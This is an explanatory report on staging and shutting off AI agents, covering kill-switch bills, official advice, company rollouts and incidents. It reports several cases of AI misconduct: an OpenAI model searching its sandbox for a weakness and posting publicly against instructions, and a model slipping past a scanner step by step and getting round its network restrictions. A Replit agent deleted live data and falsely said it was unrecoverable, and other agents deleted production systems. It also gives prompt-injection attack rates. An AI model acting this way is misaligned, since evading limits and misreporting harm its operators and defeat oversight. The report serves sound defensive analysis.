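In hiring, the second reading is more convincing. Suppose an agent ranks applicants and emails rejections, and the company turns off the emails because the ranking has gone wrong. If recruiters can still see the ranking, it still influences who gets an interview, so the switch would have to hide the ranking too. The safe course for a high-risk agent is to have both a switch for every effect, including what staff see, and a tested procedure for ending the agent's runs. Adding the procedure takes little extra work once the switches exist.

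### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US proposals of 2026 mostly concern developers shutting down models, not a switch that controls one operator's agent. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July.

Lieu's published draft covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system or one that incorporates it, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A large software company that sells agents built on a rented model could therefore qualify, but the shop would not.

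Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on the model to an earlier version. Disabling a capability is the closest to the shop's switch, although the provider would do it for many customers at once.

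The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- the technology sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
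- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last kind is very broad. An agent that granted every refund to keep complaints down would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. Any order would still have to be proportionate to the incident. The draft excludes incidents in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test, so the draft might exclude it, even though the sponsors introduced the bill less than two weeks later. The department could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs.

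A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations would cost up to $2 million a day.

Lieu argues that the government needs milder options than a complete shutdown. On 12 June, an export control directive from the Commerce Department led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. In his view, the government had to improvise with a trade instrument that gave it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His draft, however, only requires the department to consider making the graduated measures mandatory.

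The June episode gives the shop a reason to plan for losing its model without warning. The draft would require the provider to notify operators of an order as far as practicable, but the notice might come only as the model stops. The shop's retry job doesn't need a model and would keep running, so if refunds were the problem, the shop would still have to turn them off itself. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list which processes depend on which models and what those models connect to. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, suggests having alternative models available. The shop would need to do a shadow run of a different model first, so staff are the more realistic fallback for the first few days.

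### The emergency-button bills and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would apply to anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States. As Kennedy describes the bill, the model would need a kill switch, and its developer would decide when to use it. This is the main difference from Lieu's bill, under which the government could order a shutdown.

On 16 September Kennedy tried to fast-track his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's question raises a real problem of scope. If a duty covers advanced models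 in general, it reaches every product built on them, and a hospital may be worse off when its prescription checks suddenly stop. On 24 September Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill with the same name in the House.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what the shop has built, because it concerns agents inside an organisation's own network. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write standards and guidance on how to:

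- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on the organisation's systems
- verify who built and who operates each agent
- monitor agents in real time
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time

A switch that controls refunds would be one way to do the last of these. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for other companies. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and could gain customers from such standards.

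None of these bills is law. Gottheimer's office dates the introduction of the Stop Rogue AI Act to 9 September, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it a week later among bills that members had announced but not yet formally introduced. The same article reports that the House was about to break until after the November midterm elections. It also describes the Frontier Act, a House bill from July that is also aimed at developers. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

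### Advice from governments

British operators should start with the interim advice that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in a blog post on 20 August 2026. The agency urges organisations to run agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments), control their access tightly and keep people overseeing them. Formal guidance will eventually replace the post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

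According to Gulf News, the NCSC advises that in an emergency an operator may need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model, as well as ending the agent's own processes. Without that connection, an agent that has copied itself to another machine can't get new decisions from the model. For the shop, these wider stops supplement the refund switch.

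Many organisations apparently couldn't follow this advice today. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Some of these organisations may have a switch they haven't tested.

Official advice on how much authority to grant is more general. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency recommends assessing how much autonomy a system needs and how it might fail. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* describes another NCSC post, which sets the minimum condition that an organisation shouldn't yet deploy an agent if it can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. The shop could apply that condition at every stage, because an agent that staff can monitor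 at 100 drafts a day may not meet it at 1,000 automatic refunds a day.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also advise organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process. For account closures, the best alternative may be to leave the work with the shop's staff. This advice supports a cautious start, but it doesn't define rollout stages or the number of clean cases needed for promotion, so the shop can't use it to set those conditions.

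In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts to develop recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks of whether those shutoffs work. This request doesn't require companies to install anything.

As of early October 2026, the duties and recommendations compare as follows:

| Text | Who would have to act | What it requires or recommends | Binding? |
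|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/589, Article 8 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Preset limits before deployment | Yes |
| Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | The same firms | The ability to cancel unexecuted orders immediately | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Human oversight, including a way to intervene or stop the system safely | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
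| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies offering the most expensive models, or products built on them | The ability to suspend or shut down the technology, including on a government order | No, a House bill |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies selling advanced models in the US | A kill switch that the developer controls | No, a blocked attempt to fast-track it in the Senate and a House bill of the same name |
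| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, federal agencies and their contractors | Standards for finding, monitoring and revoking agents, and their use in federal purchasing | No, a House proposal |
| NCSC advice, August 2026 | Organisations that build or run agents | Limited access, oversight and emergency controls that can cut network and model links | No, interim advice |
| Joint guidance of six cyber agencies | Organisations adopting agents | Planning for failures, continuing oversight and considering simpler alternatives | No |
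| California executive order | Experts advising the state | Recommendations on emergency shutoffs and independent checks | Not on companies |

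## How AI companies have staged their own agents

Since January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released their agents in stages, based on who gets the agent, what it may do and which safeguards have to be in place first. Their launch documents are fairly detailed about all three, but rarely specify what results would have stopped a release.

### OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. The agent used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it would extend access to other plans once it was confident that the agent was safe and usable at scale. It didn't publish the number of pilot users or say what would make it confident.

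Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran its model on 100 tasks such as shopping and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) records 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were more serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

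OpenAI then limited the agent by type of action:

| Limit | Where it applied | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the task | Banking, high-stakes decisions | Refused 94% of the tasks it should have |
| Ask the user before the last step | Purchases, emails, deletions | Asked in 92% of the cases that needed it |
| Hand control to the user | Passwords, payment details | No figure |
| Pause when the user looks away ("watch mode") | Sensitive sites such as email | No figure |
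| Pause when a monitor suspects an attack | Any page | Caught all but one of 77 attacks |

The refusals and confirmations depended on the model. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the agent's standing instructions, which a researcher had obtained. Under these instructions, the model must ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects. It failed to ask in 8% of the test cases that called for confirmation, leaving the user no chance to object.

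The shop can block refunds alone because its agent has to call a refund tool, and the server can check every call. A browser agent buys something by clicking a button, and the software that carries out the click handles the "Buy" button much like any other. This makes it hard to find a point where a switch would block only purchases. Watch mode and the monitor avoid the problem by pausing the whole agent.

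The monitor was meant to catch prompt injection, and OpenAI also tested the model itself on 31 such attacks. It was susceptible to 62% of them without safeguards, 47% with warnings in the prompt and 23% in the final version. Each attack had worked on an older version at some point, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If such false alarms are independent, a task that takes 50 screens has about a 15% chance of a needless pause. After one session of attack tests, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor detected from 79% to 99% in a day.

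### The wider release of July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into a new product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the order of release: Pro subscribers the same day, Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days, and businesses and schools in the following weeks. The European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. Pro users could send 400 messages a month and most others 40, but these limits only weakly capped exposure because users could buy more messages.

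The agent gained new tools at the same time, including access to users' apps and a terminal for running commands. OpenAI restricted these tools at first. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't extract stored information about a user.

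The test results didn't all improve before this promotion:

| Test | Operator (two versions) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before a consequential action | 90.8% and 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Asks before completing a payment | No figure | 100% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% and 98% | 89% |
| Resists attacks that make it fetch private data and leak it | 58% and 75% | 67% |

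OpenAI pointed out that the attack tests covered only the model, without the monitors and confirmations around it. It also acknowledged that the new agent's overall risk was higher. The extra safeguards may well have justified the release, but outsiders can't tell whether 89% was good enough, because OpenAI hadn't published a minimum in advance.

### Claude in Chrome, from 1,000 users to every paid plan

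Anthropic's first browser agent, Claude in Chrome, is better documented. It is an extension that lets the Claude model work in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email and other accounts. The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan.

According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company blocked the agent from financial, adult and piracy sites. By default, the agent asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. Users could try an experimental autonomous mode in which it asked less often.

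Anthropic tested 123 prompt injections in autonomous mode. The injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claiming to be from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted, and the agent deleted them without checking with the user. On a smaller set of browser-specific attacks, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

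Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea. The default mode was safer than the tested one because the agent asked more questions, but his objection is still serious because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. Anthropic also wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

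The extension then spread quickly, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show:

| Date | Who had access | Some of what was new that day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September | Everyone on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs at once |
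| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and whole plans on a single approval |
| 18 December | All paid plans | Control from Anthropic's desktop app and its coding agent |

The tenfold expansion came three weeks after the pilot began, and the release notes give no new attack rate for it. The November step has evidence behind it. Anthropic reported a new test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each situation, and stated that the results had informed its decision to expand:

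| Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Old | 10.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Old | 7.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Improved | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards around the model. Anthropic still described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. If an agent faces 50 attacks, each with an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even.

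On the day of the November expansion, Anthropic also let users approve a plan once and have the agent carry it out without further questions. Adding users and giving the agent more freedom at once saves time, but it makes later problems harder to explain. If complaints had doubled in December, Anthropic would have had to work out which change caused the increase. The shop avoids this by keeping the $50 limit while it adds customers.

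### When a classifier approves the actions

In 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available, with a classifier now approving its actions by default. The classifier, a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes the release to improved defences against prompt injection.

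No attack in Anthropic's old test succeeded against the three newer models it tried, even without the extra safeguards, so the company switched to stronger attacks written by professionals. With all safeguards on, none of the new attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

Anthropic also ran the stronger attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, and 16.7% succeeded. In the test of a similar setup, the figure was 1.4% when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The two tests differ in more than the strength of the attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason for caution when promoting an agent based on an attack test. The score covers only attacks the testers knew about, and the next attacker may know better ones. Operators should repeat the test with new attacks after promotion,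 even if they haven't changed the agent.

Even with the classifier, Claude still asks for confirmation before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

Later releases have been faster. The extension took 114 days to go from 1,000 users to all paid plans. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced that a related product would reach the Pro, Max and Team plans within a week and be on by default. That product uses the same safeguards as the extension, so some of the earlier evidence applies to it too.

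### How much authority users and administrators grant

Users can restrict Claude in Chrome site by site and turn off automatic approval, but many will probably keep the default. Subscribers who never open the settings now give the agent more authority than they would have under the 2025 default.

Claude in Chrome uses the same approval mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode. People using Claude Code approved nearly every prompt, including most of the dangerous ones, which suggests that this mechanism reduces oversight less than it might seem. But approving most prompts doesn't show that people would choose to have none.

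Since December 2025, administrators on Team and Enterprise plans have been able to turn the Claude in Chrome extension on or off for their whole organisation, and to list the sites that Claude may or may not visit. On Enterprise plans, the extension is off until an administrator turns it on. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* adds that users keep the older version of the side panel until an account owner enables the newer one.

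These settings are coarser than the shop's. An administrator can block a supplier's website, but the release notes list no setting that blocks purchases on every site while letting Claude read the pages. They also don't specify how soon a change reaches browsers that are already open, or whether it interrupts a task. An administrator can find out by starting a long, harmless task in a test account, turning off the extension and timing how long the agent continues.

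### OpenAI withdraws a model and brings it back

The clearest published case of an agent being demoted occurred inside OpenAI. In spring 2026, the company gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, although the contest rules asked participants to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and several later records credit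 it.

In another case, the model bypassed a security scanner in several steps, each of which looked acceptable. A check that examines each action separately misses this, just as it would miss the shop's $200 refund paid in four parts.

OpenAI responded in this order:

1. It paused internal use of the model.
2. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
3. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs.
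4. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. The user then looks at what happened and decides whether the model may continue.
5. It put the model back into a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.
6. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

This is close to what the shop would do after an incident, and limited access is the right level at which to restart. But the evidence for restoring that access is hard to judge. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and that those they missed were all of low severity, but it gave no counts. The model also didn't always attempt the same thing in the replay as it had originally.

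OpenAI gave a low severity rating to a case in which the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. I would question that rating. The command timed out before it took effect, but the next one might not. The shop should rate errors by what the agent tried to do rather than by what happened.

OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since the model's return. Outsiders cannot calculate what failure rate this rules out without the number of runs.

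### Astra and the August pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that used its most advanced models and could execute code. In August it announced that it had also paused some training. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), a new rule came with the announcement that staff must immediately pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

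Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone follows the rule. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the top level in its risk framework. After that date, it extended the rule to all uses of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that staff had already described slowing their tests while the company improved its security.

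OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI thus staged the release by both user and action. In June, Anthropic had similarly released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. A manager there called the release "deliberately more conservative".

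OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in August about whether pausing was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But by the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

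### The September pause and how it ended

The 30-minute rule soon failed, when staff took about two and a half hours to stop the model that got round its network restrictions on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model was trying to identify somebody mentioned in a blog and consulted an outside chatbot without permission, but still couldn't name the person.

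OpenAI then paused training, testing and any use of tools for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, with code and hints from its researchers. Some reached the live internet, moved between systems and communicated with each other across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access of 20 September. It reported that the tests hadn't revealed an easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

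Giving the attackers hints made the test demanding, and finding real weaknesses is better evidence of effort than a clean result would have been. But OpenAI judged its own repairs and accepts that future models may find other gaps. Outside checks are less complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

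### What the companies publish and what they leave out

| Kind of staging | Documented | Missing from the launch and incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Plans, countries and dates, and the first two group sizes for Claude in Chrome | The number of Operator's first users, and of employees with the long-running model |
| By action | Refused tasks, categories of blocked sites, actions that need confirmation | How often real users approve or reject each kind of action |
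| By safeguard | Attack and error rates, often before and after a change | The rate at which the company would have delayed the release |
| Withdrawal | Pauses in research and internal use | The conditions for taking authority away from an agent that customers already use |

The last row matters most to an operator like the shop. All the withdrawals described above affected the companies' own research or staff. Anthropic's release notes for Claude in Chrome from August to December 2025 list only expansions, and OpenAI closed Operator's site because a broader product had replaced it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate phases with different protections. Pausing is easiest in the first two phases because no customers depend on the agent yet.

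Both OpenAI and Anthropic have some server-side controls. OpenAI's monitor could pause an Operator task, and the company could block websites and revoke a user's access. But neither Operator's system card nor Anthropic's pilot announcement describes a switch for turning off one kind of action, such as purchases, for all users at once. The companies may have such a switch and not mention it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Independent reviewers face similar gaps in information. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, marks the product's compliance with existing standards as "unsure".

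A business that buys an agent can use the contract to ask whether the vendor can turn off a single type of action, how long the shutoff takes to reach running tasks, who may order it, and when somebody last tested it. If the vendor won't answer, the buyer should keep the agent away from any account it can't risk losing, and set a spending limit with its bank or payment provider, where the agent can't change it.

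## Whether to grant authority in stages or all at once

The shop could give its agent every tool at once and rely on the cap and the kill switch. Published results don't settle whether that would be a mistake. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* observes that organisations rarely move straight from manual to fully autonomous operation, but that only describes common practice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent needs evidence to gain authority, but its experiments tested only revoking and restoring authority. The case for stages therefore rests on arguments, a few incidents and some arithmetic.

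### Five reasons for stages

An operator knows least about its agent at the start, so it should grant little authority at first and expand it in stages. This argument assumes that harm grows with authority. It fails when a single call can do most of the damage, as when a tool accepts a list of accounts and can act on all of them at once.

Each stage also lets the shop learn how the agent performs while limiting the possible loss. With a cap of $1,500 a day, a month on 10% of traffic can't cost more than $45,000 in wrong payments and will normally cost far less. The shop gets about 3,000 decisions to examine. That information is useful only if it could change what the shop does next. If the manager has already promised a full launch in March, the shop risks money to collect information it won't use.

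Stages also make a fault easier to trace, because the shop can look first at the one change it made that month. This works only if the fault appears before the next change, but faults can stay hidden. The faulty code behind Google Cloud's 2025 outage went unnoticed for two weeks.

During a slow rollout, staff also learn which drafts need a second look and find gaps in the refund policy, such as what to pay when one lamp of a pair arrives broken. This is a reason to go slowly only if somebody turns these discoveries into a new rule or prompt, and the employees who made them are still there at the next stage.

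The last argument is that the agent should get authority over irreversible actions last, because waiting keeps the choice open. The shop can pay a delayed refund tomorrow, but it can't restore an account it has deleted. This holds even if the shop learns nothing about closures in the early stages, since it can use the time to build a 30-day suspension. The argument assumes that waiting does little harm, which is true for two closures a day but not for freezing an account that a thief is emptying.

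### What the incident records can and can't tell

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) classified 199 incidents involving AI agents, of which 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. In 27 of the 199, the root cause was unchecked authority, meaning that the agent could take a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require.

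*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates real harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. Neither collection can provide an accident rate, because nobody counts the agents that had broad access and did no damage. Individual cases are still useful for asking which safeguard would have worked.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

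Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. These were only instructions to the model. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and the app used the same database for development and live data. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on that database. It also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data.

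Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The mistake harmed him much less than it might have because there was a backup.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that development and live databases would be separate. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. SaaStr believes this separation would have prevented the deletion entirely, which seems right, since the agent would have had no access to the live database.

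A kill switch on database writes would also have worked if Lemkin had used it when the code freeze began. The freeze was meant to do the same thing as a switch, but it existed only in the prompt. Using a switch after the agent started deleting data would have been too late, because the deletion took seconds.

Granting authority in stages would have helped in two ways. At an early stage, the agent would have had no write access to live data. Later, a rule that removed write access after a false report might have taken effect before the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Lemkin's complaint of 17 July that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He posted about the deletion on 18 July (SFist, 2025).

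### Amazon, December 2025

The cause of the second incident is in dispute. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

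Amazon replied the same week that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said that an engineer's role had the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

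The two accounts are compatible on the main point. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the deletion and the permissions were both causes. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain on which an operator could have acted, which makes the permissions the root cause.

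Amazon's comparison with manual work is less convincing. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen that as a repair. Permissions that are safe for a cautious person may be unsafe for an agent that acts quickly and considers drastic options.

Amazon says that correct permissions would have prevented the outage. A staged rollout would also have prevented it if the role itself had required approval for deletions. A kill switch would have helped little, since it can stop a deletion but can't shorten the rebuilding. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, which resembles the approval in the shop's stage 3.

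The parties also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon first called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

A separate dispute followed in March over outages of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference. Amazon replied that AI was involved in only one of the outages, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Controls on an agent's actions would not have prevented that outage, because a person acted on the advice. The shop's report-only stage has the same weakness if staff act on the reports without checking them.

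### What would have prevented each

Granting authority in stages depends on limiting what an agent's access tokens allow, as a later case shows. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that nothing limited what the agent could do with the access token it had found.

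| Incident | Stages | A switch | Plain access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, if the early stages had no write access | Only if turned off before the freeze | Yes, with separate databases |
| AWS | Yes, if deletion needed an enforced approval | Hardly | Yes, on Amazon's account |
| PocketOS | No, since the agent used authority that nobody had assigned to it | No, because the deletion took nine seconds | Yes, with a token limited to its purpose |

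Permanently barring the agents from deleting live data or systems would have prevented the Replit and PocketOS deletions without any stages, and the AWS outage too if the Financial Times' account is right. Stages are a rule for deciding when to loosen access controls, so they can't make up for missing ones. The three incidents are good evidence against giving a new agent broad write access, but much weaker evidence for any particular sequence of stages.

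### Objections and replies

Good conduct with little authority may not predict good conduct with more. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* makes the narrower point that evidence of skill at analysis doesn't support letting an agent act, and that evidence from a sandbox applies only to that sandbox. Larger refunds also attract better fraudsters, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The shop can address most of these problems by having the agent draft the next stage's decisions before it is allowed to carry them out, as the shop does with refunds between $50 and $200. Drafting doesn't protect against an agent that behaves well only until it has more power, so the shop also needs limits that the server enforces at every stage.

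Rare hazards may never appear in the early stages. A hazard that occurs once in 20,000 requests has a 14% chance of appearing during a month on 10% of traffic, but at full traffic it occurs every 20 days on average. The zero-failure bound supports the same conclusion. This objection is correct, and because waiting longer is a poor answer to it, staff have to create the hazards deliberately. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* mentions some ordinary ones, such as a very long inbox or an amount in the wrong unit, and the shop could test both this week.

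Model updates can arrive faster than the evidence needed to restore an agent's full authority. If the provider replaces its model every three months and each new model needs two months of staging, the agent has full authority for only one month in three. The shop can shorten staging by retesting only what the change affects. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task, based on a fixed set of test cases. It withdraws that autonomy automatically if the agent does worse on a rerun, for example after a model upgrade. A rerun takes hours, so an agent whose new model passes could regain its earlier level of autonomy in days. If the agent can't reliably pass such a rerun, it had too much authority for a product whose model keeps changing.

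People who only monitor grow inattentive, and approval fatigue weakens the stages that rely on human approval. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In it, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. This is an argument against long approval stages, but immediate launch has the same problem, because somebody still has to watch the agent, with ten times as many cases and no practice.

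Delay also keeps customers waiting. A customer who writes at midnight could have her $40 within a minute, but in shadow mode she waits for a clerk until morning. Rollouts can also stall. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which most companies use AI somewhere but many projects never leave the pilot. The obstacles they list are mainly old systems, sensitive data, unreliable models and a lack of skills, so the surveys don't show that caution caused the delay. It would still be sensible to set a date for each stage, when the manager has to promote the agent, change the plan or cancel the project.

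When an agent performs well, there is pressure to give it more authority. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) observes that people often treat more autonomy as the natural next step once a model performs acceptably. Pressure can also come from usage targets that are unrelated to the agent's record. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro.

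The record can also mislead. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who turned off their agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Two of the agents then deleted tables from production databases. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so nothing was lost and the company recorded no security incident. Both deletions would appear as successes in a log of outcomes, although nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting a table that mattered.

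Writing the promotion rules in advance makes this pressure easier to resist, particularly if the person who approves promotions has no adoption target. The shop should also count near misses, such as a refund that only the cap prevented. The pressure is a poor reason to abandon stages, because a shop that grants full authority at launch gives in to it on the first day.

### Changes that are worse halfway

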